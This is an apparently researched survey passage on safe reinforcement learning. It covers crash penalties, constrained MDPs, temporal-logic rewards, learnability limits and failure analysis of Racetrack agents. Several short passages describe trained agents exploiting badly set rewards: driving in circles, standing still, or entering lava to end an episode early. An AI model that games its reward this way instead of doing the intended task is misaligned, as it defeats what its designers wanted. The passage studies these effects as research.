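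This incentive to end the episode early can arise whenever each step has a negative reward. For example, *ROSARL* also uses a lava grid, with +1 for the goal and −0.1 per step. If the 16-move route were the only way to the goal, a robot would get 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for taking it, but only −0.1 for stepping into lava on its first move. Rewarding only the goal avoids this problem, because ending the episode early is never worth more than continuing towards a reachable goal.

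The chain is small enough to compare the formula with the exact answer. For p below 0.5, choosing a₁ instead of a₂ lowers the crash probability by 1 − 2p and raises the probability of going through the intermediate state by the same amount. That route reduces the return by 1 + 1/(1 − p) on average, so a₁ is better whenever the crash penalty is larger than that. In the formula, D is 2 and C is 1 − 2p, which gives a penalty of 2/(1 − 2p).

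| p | Crash penalty above which a₁ is optimal | Penalty from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10 |

According to the theorem in the 2023 paper, optimal policies are safe under any penalty larger than the formula's value and unsafe under any smaller one. The table contradicts the second claim. With p = 0.25 and a penalty of 3, a₁ has an expected return of −2.5 and a₂ has −2.83, so the optimal policy is safe even though the penalty is below the formula's value of 4.

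The first claim holds, with some repairs. Compared with the safest policy, an unsafe policy can gain at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)D in task rewards, provided that R_MIN is not positive and R_MAX is not negative. It also raises the hazard probability by at least C in at least one state, so a penalty above (R_MAX − R_MIN)D/C outweighs the gain. But the definition of C must exclude pairs of policies that are equally safe everywhere. Otherwise, C = 0 for any environment with two equally safe routes, and the penalty becomes infinite. Nangue Tasse and colleagues make this exception informally for their chain by counting only two "relevant" policies. Even then, the theorem guarantees only the lowest achievable risk, and with p = 0.25 the safest policy still crashes a quarter of the time.

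The claims are weaker in later versions of the work. In Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), a poster also titled *ROSARL*, diameter and controllability give only upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty. A further theorem states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The abstract of Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, presents a practical algorithm and experimental results but does not claim an exact penalty.

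That algorithm, also from the 2023 paper, tracks the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. The 2023 paper justifies leaving out C on the grounds that, in an environment with chance, accidents lower the value estimates, which makes the penalty grow. The penalty may not grow this way if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. In the two-route example, the values lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty settles at 1 unless early errors in the estimates inflate it. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 is enough to make the agent avoid the gap when the risk is 5%, but not when it is 0.5%.

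### The price of a large penalty

When the right penalty is hard to calculate, a designer could choose a very large one, but this can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 on their lava grid, where a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.25. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes with Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for every action in every state, and averaged the results over 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty that their algorithm learned gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. When they varied the probability of a random action between 0 and 0.5, the algorithm learned larger penalties for the more random grids.

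Large penalties slow learning partly because each accident distorts the estimates more. Suppose the gap has a 0.5% risk and the penalty is 17.6. After a long series of safe crossings, the estimated value of the near side is about 0.97. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, a single fall takes it to −0.89, although the true value is about 0.88. Without the penalty, the same fall would lower the estimate only to 0.87. To average out these swings, the agent has to learn in smaller steps, so it needs more crossings.

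An agent may also stop trying to reach the goal before it becomes competent. With a penalty of 17.6 and no discounting, trying to reach the goal is better than standing still only if fewer than about 5.4% of attempts end in lava. An agent early in training that reaches the goal in 90% of attempts and falls into lava in the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 − 1.76 = −0.86. Training then favours standing still, even if a little more training would have made the agent safe enough. In a racing game, some agents with high crash penalties drove in circles instead of finishing.

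Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated post on a software vendor's platform, describes a similar trade-off for damage that doesn't end the episode. The agents had to fill in squares of a grid without disturbing patterns in the way. Across a range of penalties for disturbing the patterns, agents either earned a moderately high reward or did little damage, but never both. Every agent got a worse combined score than one that did nothing.

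### A limit on the average cost

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can state how much damage is acceptable. A constrained MDP gives each step a cost c_t as well as a reward, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The limit d means the same thing regardless of the detours in a particular grid. If the cost is 1 for falling into lava and 0 otherwise, d = 0.01 allows one fall per hundred trips.

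The most common way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty and adjusts that penalty during training. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big)$$

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost with d. If the cost is too high, λ rises in proportion to the excess. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

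In the two-route example with γ = 0.99 for the reward and a cost limit of d = 0.01, λ starts at zero and the robot takes the short route. Its average cost is 0.05, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.0434/0.05, or about 0.87, the long route becomes better. (The threshold for P was slightly higher because discounting applied to the penalty too.) The average cost then drops to 0, so λ falls until the robot takes the short route again. An agent that always takes the currently better route will alternate between the two indefinitely. λ rises four times as fast as it falls, so the robot takes the short route about a fifth of the time, and the average cost over the whole of training is close to 0.01. But the designer deploys the policy from one moment in training, and if that policy takes the short route, its risk is five times the limit.

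The exact solution of the constrained problem is to choose the route at random before each trip, taking the gap with probability 20%. The average fall probability is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, which meets the limit, but the robot still runs a 5% risk on every trip through the gap. A limit on the average allows this because safe trips can offset dangerous ones.

If a hazard doesn't end the episode, a limit on the average cost may not limit the probability of a violation either. According to the 2024 *ROSARL* poster, researchers working on constrained methods usually set a high limit, such as 25. Suppose each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A limit of 25 then allows every run to spend 25 steps in hazards, so the probability of a violation can be 100%. It also allows one run in forty to spend all 1,000 steps in a hazard if the others avoid hazards entirely. The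 limit restricts the probability of entering a hazard only if it is below 1.

### From average cost to risk

If a hazard ends the episode and each accident has an undiscounted cost of 1, the average cost equals the hazard probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, therefore set a limit ω on the average cost. They prefer this to a large penalty because with a penalty the designer doesn't know how large the remaining risk is.

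Their algorithm looks for the policy that maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the expected return, ρ is the risk and ξ is the weight of the return. It starts at ξ = 0, which minimises the risk and shows whether any policy can keep it within the limit ω. It then increases ξ gradually until the risk in some state rises above ω. If the return and the risk use the same discount factor, a given ξ has the same effect as an added reward of −1/ξ for entering an error state, so halving ξ doubles the penalty.

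Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a 6 × 6 grid with a goal-only reward. Error states lined two edges, with one goal next to them and another in the opposite corner. Moves went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, the discount factor γ was 0.9 and the permitted risk was 13%. The policy with the highest return exceeded that risk on two tiles because it headed for the nearer goal. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit on every tile that was not an error state, and its average value was 0.442, compared with 0.46 for the highest-return policy. The algorithm stopped at a weight of ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that also met the limit everywhere. With equal discount factors, that weight corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6, a value few designers would have guessed from the grid.

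A chance constraint requires that something hold with at least a stated probability. In Geibel and Wysotzki's main application, the constraint is that the level and concentrations in a chemical feed tank must stay within fixed ranges throughout the run with probability at least p. Limiting the risk at each step separately would let small risks add up over the run. Earlier work had solved a simpler version of the tank problem for linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Reinforcement learning needs neither assumption, but Geibel and Wysotzki point out that their algorithm has no general guarantee of convergence when it uses neural networks or similar approximations.

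### Constrained methods in practice

A learning algorithm can fail to meet a limit even when the limit is written exactly into its objective. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their learned penalty with constrained methods in a version of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles within 1,000 steps, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained each of four algorithms ten times: TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method; TRPO-Lagrangian; constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep every update within the limit; and TRPO with the learned penalty. They set the cost limit for the two constrained methods to 0, so a policy with any chance of a collision violated it.

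Both constrained methods nevertheless kept colliding at a relatively high rate. Like plain TRPO, they learned risky policies that collected reward quickly in short episodes. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns. In a second task with one large obstacle, replacing more of the robot's actions with random ones had little effect on the failure rate. These tasks also rewarded the robot for moving towards the goal, so the size of the effect may differ with a goal-only reward.

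One alternative to adding up costs is to score a run by its worst moment, as Hamilton-Jacobi methods from control theory do, so that a hundred safe steps can't make up for one collision. According to *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (2025), earlier studies found that these methods behave far more safely than Lagrangian ones. Other researchers try to improve the constrained methods themselves. *CSPO* (2026) reports faster "safety recovery" than Lagrangian-type and penalty-based methods on navigation and locomotion benchmarks. Faster recovery is useful during training, but the agent has still left the safe region, and a comparison with other methods doesn't establish a limit on how often that happens.

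*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why the last few violations are so hard to remove. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from. The agent's estimate of which states are safe then gets worse, which makes the policy less safe. The Lagrangian method has the same difficulty. If the true risk of a fall is 1% per trip, the limit is 0.5% and each batch has 100 trips, then 37% of batches contain no falls. After each of those batches, the algorithm lowers λ even though the policy's risk is twice the limit.

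## Can a safety requirement be translated into a reward?

A penalty or a cost limit works only if the designer picks a suitable number. Researchers have therefore tried writing a logical formula that defines which runs are acceptable and having a program derive the reward from it. Ideally, any policy that is optimal for the reward would satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability. This works for some requirements, but for requirements without a time limit, the translation usually depends on facts about the environment that a learning agent doesn't have.

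### Three requirements in temporal logic

The most common language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, or LTL. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, each state has labels, such as "lava" or "goal", and a formula combines them with "not" (written ¬), "and", "or" and a few operators about time. G means "always" and F means "eventually". The formula φ U ψ means that φ holds at every step until ψ becomes true, and that ψ eventually does.

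| Requirement | Formula | What a finite recording can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter lava | G ¬lava | Only a violation |
| Reach the goal without entering lava first | ¬lava U goal | Success or a fall, but not that a wandering robot will never arrive |
| Return to the charger again and again | G F charger | Nothing |

The last formula requires that, no matter how many steps have passed, the robot will eventually visit the charger again. It must therefore visit the charger infinitely often.

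### From a formula to a reward

A program can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels one step at a time and changes state accordingly. For ¬lava U goal, three states are enough: "under way", "done" and "failed". The automaton starts in "under way". If it reads "goal", it moves to "done", and if it reads "lava", it moves to "failed". It then stays in that state.

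Combining the automaton with the MDP gives a model called the product MDP. Each of its states pairs the robot's tile with the automaton's state, so a grid of 36 tiles becomes a model with 108 states. When the robot moves, chance determines the new tile as before, and the label of that tile determines the automaton's new state. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton moves from "under way" to "done", and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of satisfying the formula.

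This reward is also sparse and terminal, so the agent still learns nothing about lava until it has reached the goal. But the automaton's memory solves the problem of the glass ornament in the gap. With the formula ¬broken U goal, knocking the ornament over moves the automaton into its "failed" state, and the robot then gets no reward for reaching the goal.

Automata can also express rules that change during a run. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses a Minecraft-like grid in which lava is forbidden until the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The program updates the automaton while the agent acts, so it never has to construct the whole product of the automaton and the environment. However, the designer again has to choose the size of a penalty, which the program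 gives when the automaton enters a state from which it can no longer accept.

The charger formula has no moment of success to reward. Its automaton enters an accepting state on every visit to the charger, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton enters that state infinitely often. An automaton with this acceptance condition is called a Büchi automaton.

### Rewards for requirements that never end

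According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues (2014) were the first to use LTL as an objective for model-free learning, where the agent doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. Hahn and colleagues (2019) then found cases in which their translation of LTL into rewards was wrong. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) compares several later constructions.

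Suppose a robot must commit to one of two chargers and, once there, charges at every step. The near charger breaks permanently with probability q after each use, so it is certain to break eventually, and a robot that chooses it satisfies G F charger with probability 0. The far charger never breaks, but the robot has a 10% chance of falling into lava on the way, so choosing it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9.

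Hasanbeig and colleagues give a fixed reward for every visit to an accepting state. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1%, the near charger has an expected return of about 91, compared with 90 for the far charger even if travel takes no time. The optimal policy therefore chooses the near charger, even though it is certain to break eventually.

Hahn and colleagues add a final state to the product. After each visit to an accepting state, the run jumps to this final state with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises its chance of getting there. A run with infinitely many visits reaches the final state with certainty. A run with only k visits reaches it with probability 1 − λᵏ, which approaches 0 as λ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that for every environment and formula there is a threshold below 1, and if λ is above it, every policy that maximises the chance of reaching the final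 state also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

The near charger leads to the final state with probability (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − q)), and the far charger with probability 0.9. The threshold is the value of λ at which the two probabilities are equal.

| Chance that the near charger breaks per use | Its chance of reaching the final state at λ = 0.99 | λ needed for the right choice |
|---|---|---|
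| 1% | 0.50 | above 0.917 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | above 0.991 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9999 | above 0.99999 |

With λ = 0.99, an optimal agent makes the right choice in the first row and the wrong one in the other two.

Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) use two discount factors instead. The agent receives 1 − γ₁ in each accepting state and 0 elsewhere. Later rewards are multiplied by γ₁ at each accepting state and by γ₂ at every other state, where γ₂ is closer to 1. A robot that charges at every step forever has a return of exactly 1. If it charges at every tenth step, with γ₁ = 0.99, its return is 0.918 for γ₂ = 0.9999 and 0.991 for γ₂ = 0.99999. So the return approximates the probability of satisfying the formula only when γ₂ is much closer to 1 than γ₁. Here too, the proof covers only parameters close enough to 1.

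In both proofs, the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, as the Blackwell discount factor does for a goal-only reward. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so nobody can calculate the threshold in advance. Alur and colleagues note that practitioners set λ to a large default value.

### No discounted reward works for every environment

Alur and colleagues also examined whether a different reward could avoid the need for such a threshold. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that produces a reward from the states, actions, labels and formula, without using the transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the formula, whatever the probabilities are. They prove that no such translation into discounted rewards exists, even for the formula F goal.

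Their counterexample has two actions at the start. Action A leads straight to the goal, or occasionally to a dead end. Action B leads to a waiting room, where the robot stays until an exit to the goal happens to open. The argument has four steps:

1. The designer has to fix the rewards, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 before knowing the probabilities.
2. Suppose A always succeeds and the exit never opens. Only A reaches the goal, so its return must be higher than B's by some margin ε.
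3. Everything that happens after step t adds at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the return. For a large enough t, this is less than half of ε.
4. Now let the exit open so rarely that the robot almost certainly waits for more than t steps, and let A fail very occasionally. Neither return changes much, so A still has the higher one. But B now reaches the goal with certainty, and A does not.

Suppose, for example, that the reward at the goal is 1 and γ = 0.99. If A succeeds 95% of the time, its expected return is 0.95. If the exit opens with probability 0.1% per step, B always succeeds but has an expected return of only 0.09. A higher γ would correct the ranking here, but an even rarer exit would make it wrong again. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run, and a small modification extends it to "never enter lava".

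Averaging reward over an endless run avoids this problem because a finite delay doesn't change the average. An agent that receives 1 at every step after reaching the goal has a long-run average of 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Alur and colleagues use this to translate reachability and safety formulas correctly. For the charger formula, they prove that no reward based only on the sequence of labels works in every environment, even with averaging. An average measures how often the robot charges, but the formula requires only that the robot keep returning to the charger, however rarely.

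### When an unseen transition reverses the best action

Even with a correct reward, the agent must still learn a good policy from a limited number of trials. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. These require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

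Their counterexample is a pair of environments, each of which can be pictured as a sealed room with a red button and a blue button. The robot must press one button at every step. One button opens a door to the goal with probability p per press, and the other opens a trapdoor into lava with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The button that opens the door is red in one environment and blue in the other.

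A robot that always presses the good button reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always presses the other falls into the lava with probability 1. With p at one in a million, the chance that neither door opens in 100,000 presses is about 90%. The robot then has no evidence about which button is which, and can only guess. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples N that any algorithm needs:

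$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For 90% confidence, N must be at least about 1,600 if p is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for every room.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC guarantee exists for safety and reachability requirements in general. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated it. For any other formula, they construct a pair of environments that reduces to the two-button example. None of the three formulas in the first table is finitary, but "reach the goal within 100 steps without entering lava first" is.

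A deadline helps because a very rare transition is unlikely to occur before it. If p is one in a million, 100 presses have at most a 0.01% chance of opening either door, so an agent that picks the wrong button loses very little.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, on the two-button problem and a second task. They counted a policy as good if its satisfaction probability was within 0.1 of the best. As they reduced p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the button problem, the algorithms needed far more samples to find a good policy 90% of the time. These experiments only illustrate the theorem, which covers every algorithm.

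### What the alternatives cost

One way around the theorem is to assume more about the environment. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) obtain a PAC guarantee by requiring the user to state the smallest non-zero transition probability. If the robot in the sealed room knows that p is at least 0.1%, about 2,300 presses have a 90% chance of opening a door, and a single opening identifies both buttons. But the agent can't learn this minimum from its trials, because a rarer transition may not have occurred yet. If the user states a minimum of 0.1% and the trapdoor opens once in a million presses, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the data may not show that the stated minimum is wrong.

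A deadline requires no such knowledge, but it guarantees nothing about later steps, where small risks add up as they do over repeated trips. A longer deadline extends the guarantee, but the agent then needs more samples.

Ashok and colleagues (2019) keep the unlimited horizon but weaken the guarantee. Their algorithm runs for a given time and returns a policy with the smallest ε it can prove. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε can be 1, so the policy may be as bad as possible.

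Other researchers change the meaning of the formula so that later steps count for less. Littman and colleagues (2017) argued for a discounted version of LTL for this reason. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* gives a general condition for learnability, roughly that a program can calculate the objective to any desired precision from a long enough initial part of the run. Discounted objectives can meet this condition, but their optimal policies may not be optimal for the original formula. At λ = 0.99, for example, an agent could learn, with a PAC guarantee, to use the charger that is certain to break.

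A fourth approach keeps the original formula and uses average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation if the reward can depend on a finite memory. It also shows that some formulas require this memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits the station and then waits elsewhere forever earns the same average reward as a car that waits in that place from the start and never visits the station, so the reward can't favour the first car.

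This result doesn't contradict the theorem about the charger formula, because the memory here can track the environment's states and actions as well as its labels. The same work gives a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1. Its policies converge to an optimal one, which no earlier algorithm was guaranteed to do without extra knowledge. But the proof doesn't give a number of steps after which a policy is good enough. In the two-button room, the algorithm would eventually choose the right button, but nobody could tell whether it had done so yet.

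### Replacing the sum with a margin

All of these methods add up or average rewards. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, score a run by margins instead, as Hamilton-Jacobi methods do. The designer provides two functions of the state s. The goal margin l(s) is negative inside the target and positive outside it. The safety margin g(s) is positive inside a hazard and negative elsewhere. Distances to the target and to the nearest hazard are a natural choice. The value of a run is

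$$\min_{\tau}\ \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau),\ \max_{\kappa \le \tau} g(s_\kappa) \Big\}$$

For each possible stopping time τ, the inner part takes the larger of two numbers: the goal margin at that time and the worst safety margin up to then. The outer minimum selects the best stopping time. Lower values are better, and a run with a negative value has reached the target without entering a hazard first. The best achievable value then satisfies a Bellman equation without a sum:

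$$V(s) = \max\Big\{\, g(s),\ \min\big\{\, l(s),\ \min_u V(s_u)\big\}\Big\}$$

where s_u is the state that follows action u.

For example, a three-state path that ends at the target might have goal margins of 2, 1 and −0.2 and safety margins of −1, −0.5 and −1. The episode ends at the third state, which has a value of −0.2. The middle state then has a value of max{−0.5, min{1, −0.2}} = −0.2, as does the start. If the middle state were in lava, with a safety margin of +0.3, both it and the start would have a value of +0.3. Reaching the goal afterwards doesn't cancel the violation, and the length of a successful path doesn't affect its value.

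But an agent can't reliably learn from this equation in its current form. Consider a robot stuck on a tile with l = 1 and g = −1. It never reaches the target, so the correct value is 1, but the equation for this tile, V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, holds for every V between −1 and 1. If the initial estimate is −0.5, the updates never change it, and the agent keeps wrongly predicting success.

Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discount factor:

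$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \min_u V_\gamma(s_u)\big\}\Big\}$$

For the stuck robot with γ = 0.9, an estimate of −0.5 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Its distance from the correct value falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and each further update reduces it by another 10%. The same happens in general, because taking a maximum or minimum never increases the largest difference between two sets of estimates, and multiplying by γ reduces it. An update with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting point. (The printed Q-learning rule takes a maximum over the next actions, but it should be a minimum, because lower values are better.)

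Discounting also makes the predictions cautious. The added term max{l(s), g(s)} is the value of stopping immediately, which is never better than the best achievable value. On the three-state path, the start has a discounted value of about −0.17 at γ = 0.99, which correctly predicts success, but +0.13 at γ = 0.9, which wrongly predicts failure. The exact solution can make this mistake, but it never predicts success where success is impossible. The set of states predicted to succeed grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1.

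This caution depends on the assumption that each action has only one outcome. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) uses a related equation for environments where outcomes are random and avoidance is the only requirement. Without discounting, its value is the probability of staying safe forever, but the update is generally not a contraction. Discounting makes the update a contraction but changes the value to the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, which can be far too optimistic. If every step has a 0.1% risk, the robot is certain to have an accident eventually, but with a discount factor of 0.99 its safety value is 0.91.

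The convergence proof also requires a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network generalises between states, so an update for one state can worsen the estimate for another. Hsu and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with simulated runs of the learned policies. The rate of false successes, in which the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy fails, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target while another tries to catch it.

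Policies trained on margins can still be better than those trained on sums. In a test with two thin obstacles, agents trained on a sum of rewards and penalties failed to steer around the obstacles from the central region, while the margin-based agent mostly succeeded. However, the discount factor γ was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the margins, which may explain part of the difference.

Hsu and colleagues remove false successes by simulating the learned policy from the current state and accepting the state only if the simulated run succeeds, rather than relying on the network's prediction. With an exact simulator and no randomness, this rules out false successes even if the policy is poor. But the result holds only for the simulated conditions. In the two-car game, they selected starting states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and searched for other sequences of moves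 by the defender. In 33% of these cases, they found a sequence that stopped the attacker.

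## How safely do trained agents behave in practice?

The guarantees so far concern optimal policies, but training rarely finds one. A trained policy can earn nearly the highest possible return and still be much more dangerous than an optimal one, because a single wrong move beside a hazard can ruin an otherwise perfect run.

Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, compared two ways of training agents to drive in a racing game. Some agents were networks trained to copy the decisions of a search program that computed the quickest way to the goal. Others used reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing and a penalty for crashing. The imitation-trained agents took greater risks, even though the decisions they copied were optimal. The quickest way passes close to the walls, which is safe for a driver who never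 makes a mistake, but a network that copies such a driver imperfectly can crash after a small error.

Suppose a trained robot walks along the edge of a lava lake for ten moves, and on 1% of them it steps sideways into the lava by mistake. It falls on 9.6% of its trips. If it kept one tile away, it would fall only after two such mistakes in a row, which happens on about 0.1% of trips, but the path would take two extra moves. With γ = 0.99, those moves reduce the return by 2%, so an agent that makes no mistakes does better at the edge, while this robot does better one tile away because it falls much less often.

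### Why training stops short of the optimum

With a goal-only reward, an agent tends to settle on the first route it finds, which is usually a short one. A robot that picks one of four directions at random gets the six moves of the short route right about once in 4,096 attempts, and the sixteen moves around the lava right about once in 4 billion. Wandering paths make both successes more common, but the short route remains much easier to find. Once the robot has reached the goal through the gap, training makes it more likely to take that route again. The long route is optimal with γ = 0.999, but a robot that has never completed it has had no reward to learn this from.

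Agents also encounter few dangerous situations during training. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a child running in front of a car. If this happens on one trip in 10,000 and the policy always handles it badly, the success rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points. An average over starting positions can also hide poor performance in one part of the map, as it hid the one risky starting tile in the earlier example.

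An agent can lose its ability to avoid a hazard, because training its network on safe moves can also change the network's value estimates for fatal ones. Many algorithms train on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores past moves and eventually overwrites the oldest with new ones. Once an agent has learned to avoid lava, it stops adding falls to the buffer, and the old ones disappear. If the network then overestimates the value of stepping into lava, the agent has to fall in again to correct the estimate.

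Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described this cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. As a remedy, they trained a second network on stored examples of safe and dangerous states to predict whether a catastrophe was near. The agent loses reward in proportion to this prediction, so it still has a reason to avoid danger when its recent experience contains no accidents.

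A larger buffer keeps accidents for longer, but they are a tiny share of the samples. For example, if an agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes of 50 moves, a buffer of a million moves contains about 20 crashes. With 32 moves sampled per update, only about one update in 1,600 includes a crash.

### Racetrack

The most detailed studies of where such agents fail use Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that has become a common test problem. A car must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. Its state is a position and a velocity, each a pair of integers. On every turn, the agent changes each component of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine possible actions. The car then moves in a straight line to its new position and crashes if the line meets a wall.

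The ground is slippery, so an action sometimes fails and the car's velocity stays the same. Gros and colleagues call the probability of this the noise. In the 2023 experiments, they set it to 50% on the maps Barto-big and River, and to 10% on Maze, whose long, narrow passages already make it difficult. A car moving one cell per turn towards a wall, with three free cells ahead, crashes if its brakes fail four times in a row, which happens with a probability of about 6% at 50% noise and 0.01% at 10% noise.

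The reward is +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash, −5 for standing still and 0 for any other move, with a discount factor of 0.99. Gros and colleagues chose these numbers by trying out different values with DQN, a standard algorithm in which a network learns to estimate the value of each action. They wanted to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and the natural reward for that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Citing earlier work, they considered this reward too sparse for training in large state spaces. In 2020, Gros, Höller and colleagues had tried combining a penalty for every step with a goal reward and a crash penalty, but training converged very poorly.

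The substitute reward doesn't always favour the policy with the highest success probability. If every run ended at the goal or in a crash, and there were no discounting, a policy with success probability p would have an expected return of

$$100p - 50(1 - p) = 150p - 50$$

and a higher p would always mean a higher return. Discounting changes this because it also rewards speed. Relative to the reward for success, the crash penalty is 0.5. In the two-route lava example, a penalty of about 0.89 was necessary to keep an optimal robot out of a gap with a 5% risk, so a penalty of 0.5 would not be enough.

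When Gros and colleagues raised the penalty, the agents learned to drive in circles. Circling forever has a return of 0, as standing still does in the lava grid, and the car avoids the −5 for standing still because it keeps moving. Without discounting and with a penalty of 50, an attempt to reach the goal has a higher expected return than circling only if its probability of success is above one third. A larger penalty raises that threshold.

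### Where the agents failed

To find an agent's weak points, Gros and colleagues simulated many runs from every free cell of a map and coloured each cell by the average return or by the share of runs that reached the goal. On the Maze map, the DQN agents did worst when they started in dead ends or in the two right-hand corners, far from the goal at the top left. To leave a dead end, the car first has to move away from the goal, so an agent that has only learned to get closer to the goal gets stuck.

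These failures hardly affected average return, and most of the DQN policies were close to optimal by that measure. On Maze, an agent trained with dueling DQN, a variant with a different network design, had about the same average return as improved versions of the algorithm but did clearly worse in the difficult regions.

An agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, drove perfectly near the goal line but could not find the goal from most of the map. Gros and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward, which policy-gradient methods generally handle badly. They also point out that part of the danger on Maze is unavoidable, because with 10% noise, crossing the map carries a high risk of a crash under any policy. A red cell on such a map can therefore mean that the policy is bad or that the starting position is inherently dangerous.

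### Evaluation stages

Gros and colleagues use the same tests during training to decide what the agent should practise. After 10,000 ordinary episodes, the program pauses training and uses deep statistical model checking, which is based on simulated runs, to estimate the agent's performance from each cell. It repeats this evaluation every 10,000 episodes, up to 110,000 episodes.

The results can change where new episodes start. If E_i is the performance from cell i, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new probability of starting there is

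$$p_i = \frac{(1 - E_i + \epsilon)\,\beta_i}{\sum_j (1 - E_j + \epsilon)\,\beta_j}$$

where β_i is the original starting probability and ε is 0.2. With equal original probabilities, a cell with a success rate of 35% has a weight of 0.85, and one with 95% has a weight of 0.25. The agent then starts from the weaker cell 3.4 times as often.

An earlier version of the method lacked the constant ε, so the agent never started from a cell with a perfect score. Gros and colleagues found that adding ε made training more stable and stopped the agent from forgetting what it had learned. With DQN, the agent probably forgot because moves from the mastered cells became too rare in the samples. Those moves were not overwritten, since the replay buffer had room for 100 million moves and 110,000 episodes of at most 100 moves produce no more than 11 million.

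A second method changes which stored moves the network learns from and leaves the starting positions unchanged. It labels each move in the replay buffer with the cell where its episode started, and trains more often on moves from episodes that started in weak cells. The method requires a replay buffer, so it doesn't work with A2C.

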